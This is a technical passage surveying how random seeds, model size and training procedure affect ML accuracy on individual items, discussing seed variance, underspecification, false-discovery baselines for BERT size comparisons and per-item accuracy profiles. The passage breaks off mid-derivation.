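Most of the variation came from independent errors on single pictures. For example, 36.2% of the runs labelled one picture correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the errors were independent, about 22.0% of the runs (0.362 × 0.607) would label both correctly, and the observed figure was 21.8%. A single run shows only whether each picture was labelled correctly, so it is hard to separate seed noise from real differences on single items.

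If errors on n items are independent, and a run gets item i wrong with probability εᵢ, the variance of the test score between runs is

(1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the fully trained networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess measures how much the runs differ in accuracy on the underlying distribution, because independent errors would average out over unlimited new pictures. That difference is about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points, and Jordan's more exact calculation gives 0.033. The corresponding figure for 1,000 runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet was also 0.034, so a seed that happens to score well on the test set has almost no advantage on new data.

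This result depends on training length. Networks trained for only four passes through CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.56 points on the test set and about 0.52 points on the underlying distribution, so some really were better than others.

The agreement result also explains why fully trained networks vary on the test set. On a two-class test, if a run gets item i wrong with probability εᵢ, two runs disagree on that item with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If the ensemble is calibrated, the average disagreement equals the error e, so the variance of the test error across runs is about e/(2n) for n items. With 10,000 items and an error of 5%, this gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Jordan divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in each of the 511 possible ways and found that the formula predicted the spread very closely. A developer can therefore estimate the seed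 noise from one run's error, without retraining.

Jordan reports two exceptions, the first of which is unstable training. Jordan took two sizes of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each 1,000 times, adapting it to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. For the larger model, training repeatedly and keeping the best run does help.

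The second exception is a shift between the training and test data. The ImageNet networks performed nearly equally on ImageNet's own distribution, but on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same classes, the standard deviation across runs was 0.257 points. Jordan estimates that, on average, a group of 50 such runs contains a pair of networks that differ by a full point. Two other shifted test sets also showed much more variation than ImageNet, and Jordan did not know why.

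### Equal scores and different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examines how retraining with a new seed changes a model's behavior outside the ordinary test set. It defines a training pipeline as underspecified if the pipeline can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) summarize the experiments that they and their co-authors ran to test whether they are.

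In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the seed. The copies performed almost equally well on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of pictures with damage such as pixelation or motion blur. For some types of damage, accuracy varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than on clean pictures. A network's accuracy on one type of damage also poorly predicted its accuracy on another. Pretraining on a far larger collection of 300 million pictures did not remove the pattern.

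In another experiment, which used models built on BERT, the seed could affect how much a model relied on correlations involving gender, such as the one between gender and occupation. This difference need not affect accuracy on the ordinary test, but it could matter a good deal to someone who uses the model to process job applications.

The researchers found similar variation in medical models. Networks that detect eye disease from retinal photographs differed more across seeds on images from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test images. Networks that recognize skin conditions had stable overall accuracy across seeds, but their accuracy on particular skin types varied more.

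These results are compatible with Jordan's. One run can be better than another over a whole distribution only if errors on different items are correlated across runs. On familiar pictures, each run gets a different scattering of difficult items wrong, and the totals are almost the same. A run that handles pixelation badly is likely to fail on many pixelated pictures, so its failures do not average out. The training data contain little that would favour one way of handling pixelation over another, so the seed can determine which one a run learns. Jordan's ImageNet runs fit this account, since their accuracy varied over seven times as much on the drawings as on ImageNet's own distribution.

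A developer can therefore ignore the seed when only accuracy matters and the new data will resemble the test data. Otherwise, choosing between seeds may be worthwhile, but only if the developer tests for the property that matters. D'Amour and Heller recommend designing such stress tests for each application, and they expect the tests to need revision as conditions change.

### Agreement on unfamiliar data

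Estimating accuracy without labels would be most useful on unfamiliar data, where labels are often missing. The theorem still applies there if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, which is not guaranteed. Nakkiran and Bansal warned that the match degrades on inputs from other sources. Jiang and colleagues had mixed results with PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. When trained on one style and tested on another, pretrained networks roughly satisfied the equality except from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs.

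Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy, because agreement only has to rise and fall with accuracy, not equal it. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets that differ from the training data. They compared each method's ranking of the models with the true ranking using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

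A method based on agreement between models had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 test sets, more than any of the other nine methods. The correlation was 0.973 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual viewpoints, and 0.933 on the most severely damaged images in ImageNet-C. Many of the models differed in design as well as in seed, so this tests a broader use of agreement than the original conjecture did.

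The failures were serious, though. The correlation was −0.637 on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, and −0.530 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from which Yu and colleagues tested only the images of ill women. Someone who chose a model by agreement on either dataset would tend to choose a worse one.

Yu and colleagues suspect that networks are overconfident on particular groups. In the CelebA photographs, blond hair is much more common among women, and networks tend to confidently label blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues did not measure calibration in these comparisons, so this remains a conjecture, but it is consistent with how the method works. Models that have learned the same shortcut make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake does not raise their disagreement rate. On the blond men in CelebA, the correlation between the agreement ranking and the true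 ranking was only 0.162.

### Fifty transformers and one task

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, repeated the seed experiment on a number theory task with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank describes how many independent families of rational solutions it has. Konda trained 50 small transformers with different seeds to predict from 128 numbers computed for each curve whether its rank was 0 or 1. They were right on 98.7% of rank-0 curves and 99.5% of rank-1 curves.

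Pairs of the transformers gave the same answer on 99.2% of test curves on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%. Their weights, however, were far apart. For each of the 1,225 pairs, Konda moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measured accuracy along the way. The lowest accuracy on the path averaged about 44%, which is worse than guessing between two options. This drop does not show that the networks computed their answers differently, because Konda did not align their internal units before mixing the weights, and reordering a network's units changes its list of weights but not its function.

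Konda concludes that all 50 networks effectively compute the same function. The agreement figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the error was about 0.9%, so two networks would agree on at least 98.2% of curves even if they never made the same mistake. The observed disagreement of 0.8% is close to the error, as the agreement conjecture predicts for ordinary classifiers, and implies that two networks share slightly more than half of their errors. Measures that correct for accuracy, discussed later with language models, more clearly separate agreement due to high accuracy from agreement due to shared errors.

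The test curves were also similar to the training curves. About 60% of them had a counterpart in the training set with the same 128 numbers and rank. Accuracy was nearly as high on the remaining curves, at 98.9% for the one network that Konda examined in detail, so the networks had not simply memorized the answers. But all the curves came from the same range of a single database. The ImageNet networks also looked interchangeable on familiar data, and their differences appeared only when researchers changed the pictures.

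## Large and small language models compared example by example

A larger language model usually has a higher average score than a smaller one of the same design. It could be at least as good on every item, or gain on many items and lose on a few. Earlier evidence on this was indirect and mixed. Some researchers had found that larger pretrained models coped better with unfamiliar data, and others that larger models without pretraining did worse on rare groups of inputs. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues tested the question directly in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021).

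Zhong and colleagues trained five sizes of BERT, from Mini (4 layers) to Large (24 layers). They pretrained each size on general text with 10 random seeds, then fine-tuned each pretrained model 5 times on each of three tasks, giving 50 networks per size and task. In the main task, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two tasks were recognizing duplicate questions (QQP) and judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2).

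### Comparing one run of each size

The simplest approach is to train one model of each size and look for items that only the smaller one gets right. BERT-Large did worse than BERT-Base, the next size down, on 4.5% of MNLI items and better on 7%, a net gain of 2.5 points.

But two copies of BERT-Base that differed only in their fine-tuning seed also disagreed on about 8% of items, though their accuracies were only 0.1 points apart. Each copy was therefore "worse" than the other on about 4% of items. That is nearly as many apparent losses as the 4.5% for the larger model, so the 4.5% figure is almost no evidence about the effect of size.

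Large makes fewer errors than Mini, but which items it gets wrong depends more on the fine-tuning seed. Zhong and colleagues divided the variance in correctness on single items into a part due to pretraining and a part due to fine-tuning. From Mini to Large, the pretraining part fell from 0.017 to 0.007, while the fine-tuning part rose from 0.036 to 0.043. The share of items on which two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model differ in correctness is twice the fine-tuning part, or about 7% for Mini and 9% for Large.

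### A baseline for false discoveries

Zhong and colleagues instead compared pointwise accuracies, which they estimated by averaging over runs. Even with many runs, some items will appear to get worse by chance, so they also estimated how many of these false discoveries to expect. For Mini and Large, the method works as follows:

1. For each item, subtract the share of Mini runs that are right from the share of Large runs that are right.
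2. Find the share of items for which this difference is at or below some negative threshold t, such as −0.4.
3. Rearrange the same runs into two mixed groups, each with half of the Mini runs and half of the Large runs. The groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is due to chance.
4. Find the share of items for which the difference between the mixed groups is at or below t, and subtract it from the share in step 2.

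Let D(t) be the share from step 2 and B(t) the share from the mixed groups. If all the runs are independent, then for every t,

true share of worsening items ≥ E[D(t) − B(t)],

where a worsening item is one on which Large has the lower pointwise accuracy.

The proof goes item by item. An item that worsens adds 1 to the count on the left and at most 1 to the count on the right, so it cannot violate the inequality.

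For any other item, Large is at least as likely as Mini to be right. Swapping the Mini runs in the first mixed group with the Large runs in the second leaves only Large runs in the first group and only Mini runs in the second, as in the real comparison. On these items, the swap cannot lower the first group's chance of being right or raise the second's, so it cannot make a large drop from the second group to the first more likely. The mixed groups therefore produce at least as many false discoveries on these items as the real comparison does, and subtracting B(t) removes enough of them on average.

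In an invented test of 1,000 items, each model size has two runs. An item is an apparent loss (t = −1) if both Mini runs get it right and both Large runs get it wrong. The two mixed groups each have one Mini run and one Large run, and an item is a loss if both runs in the first group get it wrong and both runs in the second get it right.

| Number of items | Mini's pointwise accuracy | Large's pointwise accuracy | Expected apparent losses | Expected losses between mixed groups |
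|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 120 | 10% | 90% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 90% | 10% | 19.7 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | **32.2** | **13.7** |

The difference is 18.5 items, so the method would give an estimate that at least 1.8% of items get worse. The true figure is 3%. Comparing one run of each size would show about 75 apparent losses, or 7.5%, two thirds of them on items where the two sizes are equally good.

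### How many items get worse

With all 50 runs of each size, the method gave a bound of 6% for Mini against Large on MNLI. But the theorem requires independent runs, and fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model are not independent.

Zhong and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose one in ten pretrained Mini models always gets a certain item right after fine-tuning and the rest never do, while every Large model gets it right in 20% of fine-tuning runs. Large is better on average. But with two pretrained models of each size, there is a 1% chance that both Mini models always get the item right, which makes Large appear 80 points worse. The mixed groups can never differ by more than 50 points, so comparing them would not reveal this error.

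To avoid the problem, they combined the five fine-tuned copies of each pretrained model into an ensemble, giving 10 independent sets of answers for each size. Large was then at least 40 points worse than Mini on 4.22% of items, compared with 0.35% for the mixed groups. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a bound of 3.87%. Large's average accuracy was about 10 points higher than Mini's. On 0.48% of items, all ten Mini ensembles were right and all ten Large ensembles were wrong.

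Zhong and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest bound. They estimate that this inflates the bound by about a tenth for this pair, so 3.5% may be more accurate. For Base against Large, the bound was 1.2%, far below the 4.5% from single runs. These bounds are minimums, and the method can miss items that get only slightly worse.

The bounds for all three tasks are below. They use all 50 runs as if they were independent, so they are somewhat too high.

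| Task | Mini's accuracy | Large's accuracy | Items on which Large is better | Items on which Large is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 74.3% | 83.8% | at least 21.4% | at least 5.9% |
| QQP | 87.3% | 91.0% | at least 10.7% | at least 3.6% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 94.8% | at least 5.7% | at least 2.0% |

Zhong and colleagues pretrained on shorter passages than usual to save computation. This barely affected Mini but left Large 3 points less accurate on MNLI than the original BERT-Large. Some of the losses may therefore come from the shorter passages rather than from size.

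The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the standard way to handle many simultaneous tests. For each item, a significance test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing such a large drop if the larger model were really no worse. The researcher chooses a tolerable share of false discoveries, q, and finds the largest share of items, s, whose p-values all fall below s × q. The researcher then estimates that at least s × (1 − q) of the items get worse. For example, if q is 25% and 4% of items have p-values below 0.01, the estimate is 3%.

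Zhong and colleagues used the most favorable q for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but their own method always gave a higher bound. For Mini against Large, their method gave bounds of 4.0% with 10 pretrained models of each size and 1.9% with only two, while Benjamini-Hochberg gave 1.9% and zero. For Base against Large, Benjamini-Hochberg gave a bound of zero even with 10 models of each size.

The standard procedure fails with few runs because it tests each item separately. With two runs of each size, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, so the procedure can't report any items unless more than a sixth of all items reach that value. The mixed groups also use information from the other items. On most items, every run is right or every run is wrong, so chance rarely produces a complete reversal.

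### Faulty labels

On the worsening items, Large was at least 90 percentage points less accurate than Mini. If these items had wrong labels, Large might be answering them correctly. To check, the first author examined 100 items for each task without knowing which were worsening items and which came from the rest of the test.

| Task and group | Label correct | Label defensible | Label wrong | Unsure |
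|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, worsening | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| MNLI, other | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| QQP, worsening | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP, other | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| SST-2, worsening | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2, other | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |

Faulty and debatable labels were more common among the items on which Large did worse than Mini, but did not account for most of them. One mislabelled item described a dish as "unusual" and was marked as implying that the dish is common. On a correctly labelled item, Large nearly always gave the wrong answer on whether "Impossible" implies "Cannot be done", which Mini nearly always got right. The second author repeated the check with similar results, but neither author found a pattern in the correctly labelled items.

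These extreme cases make up 0.91% of MNLI. If two thirds have correct labels, Large is drastically worse on about 0.6% of the test for reasons other than wrong labels. Zhong and colleagues did not check the labels of the items with smaller drops, which make up most of the 4%.

Faulty labels seem to explain more of the losses among recent models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items. For each item, they fitted curves relating a model's overall ability to its chance of answering correctly, and flagged the item if a falling curve fitted better than a rising one. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had wrong labels or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. More able models therefore did worse on about 170 apparently sound items, under 1% of those they fitted.

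The 81% may be too high, because GPT-5.4 made the final judgment on each label using assessments from several strong models. If strong models share a mistake on an item, that mistake would both get the item flagged and cause its correct label to be judged wrong. Still, if today's better models do worse on an item, it makes sense to check its label first.

### What repeated training costs

Pretraining the 50 BERT models took about 3,840 hours on an eight-core TPU, a Google chip for machine learning, and fine-tuning took another 1,200, for a total of 210 days on one device. Zhong and colleagues pretrained 10 models of each size because they first tried the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which required that many. Their own method needs only two of each size to show that worsening items exist, which would have cut pretraining by 80%. Using ten instead of two roughly doubled the bound for Mini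 against Large.

Even BERT-Large, at about 340 million parameters (adjustable weights), is tiny by current standards. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine new training runs at each of five sizes of a more modern language model, adding to the one run already public at each size. Computing costs kept the largest size to 410 million parameters. They mention a set of 10 runs at 7 billion parameters, but the intermediate versions of those runs are not public.

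Seeds still mattered in these newer models. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often runs gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two science tests, agreement between runs of the same size was only about 0.5 at the end of training.

For most people, the affordable alternative is to reuse other people's runs, so Zhong and colleagues urged researchers to publish their models' answers to each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* repeated the call in 2026.

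### Asking large models to be brief

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 existing models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than 5 percentage points. The larger models won by that margin on 48.1% of the problems.

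Hakim suspected that large models were making errors because their answers were too long, and tested seven models on the 115 problems with different instructions. With the original prompts, the three small models averaged 84.4% and the four large ones 40.2%, a gap of 44.2 points. When the prompts asked for brief answers, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1, so the gap fell to 14.8. On the mathematics problems and one set of science problems, the large models overtook the small ones.

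Hakim does not control for chance as Zhong and colleagues did. Each model answered each problem once, always choosing the most probable next token, and Hakim did not compare groups that mixed small and large models. The 5-point threshold does little to rule out chance differences. Hakim's text gives 10 small and 11 large models, so one model's answer shifts its group's average by 9 or 10 points. If all 21 had an even chance of solving a problem regardless of size, the small ones would lead by more than 5 points about 40% of the time. The problem is worse if the appendix is right, because it lists only four models with at least 70 billion parameters, all of them versions of Llama.

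Hakim compared small and large models on the 115 problems and found p-values below 0.001, but had chosen those problems because the small models did better on them. A test on problems chosen this way would probably find a difference even if the small models had done better on all 115 by chance.

One could run a partial check without new training by repeatedly dividing the existing models into groups of mixed size and counting the problems on which one group leads by more than 5 points. This would be weaker than the BERT baseline because the models also differ in design and training data. Sampling several answers from each model would also help, because Wang warns that noisy answers make it impossible to reliably blame individual questions. But answers from one model share a training run, so they are not independent in the way the theorem requires.

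The selection also complicates the brevity result. Suppose a large model would solve a problem under four out of five reasonable wordings but fails under the original one. Selecting problems that large models failed includes many such cases, so almost any new wording would raise their scores. Small models, which succeeded on the selected problems, would tend to lose a little. Both changes appeared in the results. Hakim did not test a neutral rewording, which would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. However, Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the large models in this experiment were especially prone to long answers.

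Some of the brief prompts also changed the instructions about answer format. The original multiple-choice prompt had only "Answer:" after the question, and a response counted as wrong if the marking program could not find a letter in it. The brief prompt explicitly asked for the letter. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the original prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the gap did not shrink, going from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim argues that these questions need longer reasoning, but clearer instructions about answer format would produce the same pattern. The mathematics problems are better evidence for the effect of brevity because their brief prompt specified no answer format, but there were only 13 of them.

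Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly. At that error rate, about 690 of the study's 46,035 responses would be misread, and these are likely to be concentrated in the problems that large models seem to fail. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, shows how large such effects can be. In one case, the marking program took the first answer letter in a model's explanation as its choice, which put the model 48 points away from its peers. In another, a placeholder in the prompt caused four of ten models to give unusable answers, and removing it fixed all four.

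Comparing sizes under one prompt also measures how well that prompt and its marking rules suit each size. If a large model can solve a problem once the prompt is reworded, its original failure is not evidence that size made it less able. The BERT comparison doesn't depend on prompts, because each network was fine-tuned to output a label directly, with training settings tuned separately for each size. It is therefore stronger evidence that a larger model can be worse on particular items, although its models are much smaller.

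Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on basic arithmetic in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* and found independent evidence that longer answers do not always help. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.9% with about 380 tokens per answer, while a version trained to reason at length scored 72.2% with about 6,070. But forcing reasoning models to stop at 1,024 tokens cut accuracy from 72% to as little as 44%. They also report that the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 beat the 32-billion one by 86.5% to 84.1%. Each score has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the smaller model's lead could easily be chance.

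## One image followed through training

Comparing a small model with a large one gives two points on each item's curve. Performance on an item could rise, fall and rise again between those points, and the comparison would show only a gain. Kaplun, Ghosh and their co-authors traced whole curves by repeatedly testing image classifiers on the same pictures during training.

### From an amount of training to a profile

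Let n be an amount of some resource, and let T(n) be the distribution of models that a training procedure produces with that amount. Two models drawn from T(n) differ in their random seed, and also in their training data if the procedure picks the data at random. Each model f takes an input x and returns a probability for every label. For an item z = (x, y), where y is the correct label, let Acc_z(n) be its pointwise accuracy over models drawn from T(n), and let Acc(n) be their global accuracy. Kaplun and colleagues define two curves:

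- The accuracy profile is A_z(p) = Acc_z(n(p)), where n(p) is the amount of the resource at which the global accuracy equals p.
- The softmax profile is S_z(p) = E[f(x)] for f drawn from T(n(p)). It gives the mean probability of each label, right or wrong.

Here is an invented item, tested with 50 runs of one procedure:

| Passes through the data | Global accuracy | Runs that label the item correctly | Pointwise accuracy |
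|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10 of 50 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 55% | 40 of 50 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 70% | 25 of 50 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 80% | 45 of 50 | 0.9 |

The accuracy profile plots the last column against the second, so A_z(0.55) = 0.8 and A_z(0.70) = 0.5. The plot does not show the number of passes.

Global accuracy makes a better horizontal axis than n because amounts of different resources have no common unit. One pass through the data affects different network designs differently, and neither effect compares directly with that of a thousand extra training pictures. A pretrained network may also need far fewer passes than a new one to reach 80% accuracy. When both networks are compared at 80% global accuracy, any difference between their profiles must come from which items they get right.

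Because the axis is global accuracy p, the mean of A_z(p) over all items is p by definition, so the average profile is the diagonal. If one item's profile lies above the diagonal at some p, others must lie below it there.

The definition works only if global accuracy rises with n, because otherwise several values of n could give the same p. Kaplun and colleagues assume this, and note that a developer can ensure it by stopping training early.

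### The networks

Kaplun and colleagues trained 10 copies each of three standard networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169) on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data. They tested each copy at about 40 checkpoints, which are saved versions of the partly trained network.

On CIFAR-10, they used two designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. They trained each from random starting weights and also fine-tuned versions they had pretrained on a shrunken copy of ImageNet. They ran each of these four procedures 50 times, with a new random subset of the training images each time.

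The resource was always training time. This choice saves a lot of computation because a single run provides every point on its curve, whereas varying the amount of data or the size of the network would require a separate run for each point. The 30 ImageNet runs still took 2,700 passes through the training set. Once the checkpoints exist, adding a picture takes little computation, since each saved network only has to label that picture.

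### Four types of item

Kaplun and colleagues sort items into four types by the shape of their accuracy profiles.

Even poor classifiers usually get easy items right. Some easy items come from outside the training distribution, such as a shed painted to look like a school bus.

Even the best classifiers get **hard** items wrong, and the softmax profile helps explain why. If the networks end up assigning most of their probability to another label, the picture may be ambiguous or mislabelled. On other hard items, the probability stays spread over many labels, and the correct one is not among the top five.

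**Compatible** items have profiles close to the diagonal, so a classifier with 60% global accuracy has about a 60% chance of getting them right.

**Non-monotone** items have profiles that fall over some range, where better classifiers do worse than weaker ones. One example is a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a soccer ball. Only the stronger classifiers detect the ball, which lowers the probability they assign to "Dalmatian". The label is at fault here because the picture has two reasonable answers.

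A photograph of corn cobs shows that a picture with a clear label can also be non-monotone. At low resolution, the rows of kernels look like a honeycomb, and weak classifiers label them that way. Somewhat better classifiers rule out honeycomb but are not yet sure that the picture shows corn. The entropy of the softmax output, H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, measures this uncertainty, where p_k is the probability of label k. With invented numbers, a network that gives honeycomb 90% and corn 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits. One that gives corn 40% and two other labels 30% each has an entropy of 1.57 bits, so it is less certain even though it favours the right answer.

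To count the types, Kaplun and colleagues first compute a score for how much each profile falls. If the score is above 0.1, the item is non-monotone. Otherwise, they compare the profile with three templates, f(p) = 1 for easy, f(p) = 0 for hard and f(p) = p for compatible, and choose the closest by squared distance.

Many ImageNet items were compatible, as were many in ImageNet-v2, a newer test set collected in a similar way. Three collections of more unusual pictures had fewer compatible items and more hard ones. Within each dataset, the proportions were similar for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

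The templates are too coarse to show how networks learn an item. Suppose that every run suddenly learns an item when global accuracy passes 50%. On a scale from 0 to 1, this step-shaped profile has a squared distance of 1/2 from the easy and hard templates but only 1/12 from the compatible one. The rule counts a sudden jump anywhere between about 18% and 82% global accuracy as compatible. Kaplun and colleagues say one might have expected to find such jumps instead of compatible items, but their totals don't show which of the two is more common.

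Averaging over runs causes a similar problem. Suppose the network in each run learns an item suddenly, but the global accuracy at which this happens is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across runs. The average profile is then exactly the diagonal, which makes it look as if networks learned the item gradually, although none did.

### Scoring the falls

The non-monotonicity score of a profile P adds up all its falls and ignores its rises:

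nmono(P) = ∫₀¹ max{0, −dP/dp} dp.

Accuracy on the invented item in the table rises to 0.8, falls to 0.5 and then rises to 0.9. Only the fall counts toward the item's score, which is 0.3. Comparing the start and end of training would miss the fall, because the item ends at its highest accuracy. The score is 0 only if the profile never falls.

The score can exceed the height of the scale, which is 1 for accuracy, because it adds up separate falls. A profile that falls from 1 to 0.2, recovers to 1 and falls to 0.2 again scores 1.6. Kaplun and colleagues state that the score cannot exceed the height of the scale, but this is true only of a single fall.

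Random errors therefore accumulate as well. With 10 runs per network, as on ImageNet, pointwise accuracy changes in steps of 0.1. If just two runs go from right to wrong between checkpoints, the unsmoothed profile falls by more than the threshold.

On CIFAR-10, Kaplun and colleagues had 50 runs and smoothed the profiles with a Gaussian filter of width 2, which blends each value with its neighbours. This may still leave too much noise. If every network trained from scratch had a 50% chance of getting an item right at each of the 60 checkpoints, and its answers were independent, chance alone would give an expected score of about 2.4 before smoothing and, if the filter runs over checkpoints, about 0.2 after it. The item would count as non-monotone even though its true profile is flat.

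Real networks tend to keep their answers from one checkpoint to the next, so the actual noise is smaller, but it is hard to say how much. Heavier smoothing would reduce the noise further but could erase short, genuine falls. A better check would be to split the 50 runs in half and see whether the same items fall in both halves, or to estimate false discoveries from mixed groups, as Zhong and colleagues did for BERT.

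There is good evidence that at least some of the falls are real. Kaplun and colleagues collected the pictures with the largest falls for ResNet-18 into a new test set, CIFAR-10-Neg. DenseNet-121 also did worse on this set as its global accuracy rose.

### Equal accuracy with and without pretraining

To compare two training procedures, Kaplun and colleagues measure how far apart their softmax profiles are at equal global accuracy. The profile distance between procedures T₁ and T₂ is

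D(T₁, T₂) = average over items z of ∫₀¹ d(S_z,T₁(p), S_z,T₂(p)) dp,

where d is the total variation distance between the two sets of label probabilities. For example, suppose that at 75% global accuracy one procedure gives a picture 80% cat and 20% dog, while another gives it 50% cat, 40% dog and 10% deer. The distance on that picture is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. The profile distance averages such figures over the whole range of accuracies and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures.

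Networks with the same training history had similar profiles even when their designs differed. ResNet-18 trained from scratch was much closer to DenseNet-121 trained from scratch than to a pretrained ResNet-18. Two other measures of distance between probabilities gave the same grouping. Plotting average scores against each other could not have shown this grouping, because the networks were compared at the same average score.

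Pretraining also made most of the CIFAR-10 test set compatible. Far fewer items were non-monotone, and there were almost none on which entropy rose with global accuracy. The pictures and labels were the same, so an item's type, including whether it is non-monotone, depends on the training procedure as well as the item.

It is less certain that pretraining itself caused the whole difference, because the two groups also differed in other ways:

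| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures per run | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Passes through those pictures | 30 | 3 |
| Initial learning rate (size of each weight update) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | yes | no |
| Checkpoints per run | 60 | 30 |

A network trained with smaller steps for a tenth as many passes has less opportunity to lose an answer. The number of checkpoints also matters. Under the same assumptions as before, chance would add about 0.1 to the score of a pretrained profile and about 0.2 to the score of a from-scratch profile. Training networks from scratch on the shorter schedule would help separate these effects, though they might not reach the same global accuracy.

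The similarity between designs is better controlled, since ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 shared all these settings within each group, but it is still only approximate. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the same classes, Kaplun and colleagues compared the two designs' accuracy on each picture when their overall accuracy was equal. The average difference was noticeable but much smaller than if the designs had been unrelated. They call this weak evidence that networks with the same overall curve also have similar curves on individual items.

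### What simple theories of learning predict

Kaplun and colleagues define three properties that one might expect of a learner:

- **Accuracy monotonicity:** more resources never lower the pointwise accuracy of any item.
- **Universality of instance difficulty:** if one item is harder than another for one learning algorithm, it is at least as hard for every other algorithm in the set.
- **Entropy monotonicity:** more resources never raise the expected entropy of the output on any item.

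They then check these properties in three simplified theories of learning. One, proposed in 2019 to explain how accuracy carries over to new test sets, gives each classifier a skill s and each item a difficulty d. The classifier gets the item right with probability Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Raising s raises this probability for every d, so accuracy is monotone. The order of the items by d is the same for every classifier, so difficulty is universal. A network that improves overall but gets worse on corn cobs does not fit this theory.

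Another theory divides the space of inputs into small cubes and fits a simple function in each. More resources mean smaller cubes and smaller errors everywhere. This gives a pointwise scaling law: there are constants C and α such that every item's accuracy exceeds 1 − C·n^(−α). The law is weaker than accuracy monotonicity, because an item can temporarily get worse as long as it stays above the rising bound.

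The third theory is Bayesian inference, in which the learner starts with a prior, a probability for every possible state of the world, and updates it as data arrive. Suppose the prior is correct, meaning its probabilities match how the world and the data really arise. Let p_n be the learner's probabilities for an item's label after n observations. The proof has three steps.

1. The next observation is z with probability α_z and would change the learner's probabilities to p_z. These possible new probabilities average out to the old ones, so p_n = Σ_z α_z p_z.
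2. Entropy is a concave function, which means that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Therefore H(p_n) ≥ Σ_z α_z H(p_z), and expected entropy cannot rise.
3. The learner answers with its most probable label. Since the prior is correct, it is right with probability max_y p_n(y). The maximum is convex, so max_y p_n(y) ≤ Σ_z α_z max_y p_z(y), and the expected accuracy cannot fall.

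Suppose a learner gives a blurred picture a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. It answers "cat" and has a 60% chance of being right. It then receives a clue that points to the right animal 70% of the time. Following the clue raises its chance of being right to 70%.

However, the third step treats the label as random, while accuracy monotonicity concerns an item whose label is fixed. If the picture is a cat, the learner was always right before the clue and is right only 70% of the time after it. Its accuracy on dogs rises from 0% to 70%. An ideal learner can therefore get worse on a particular item, so a falling accuracy profile does not by itself show that a network learns badly.

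With the label fixed, what cannot fall on average is the probability that the learner gives to the correct answer, as Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*. Let π be the prior probability of the true answer, ρ_j the probability of observation j if that answer is true, and λ_j the overall probability of observation j. By Bayes' rule, the expected new probability of the true answer is

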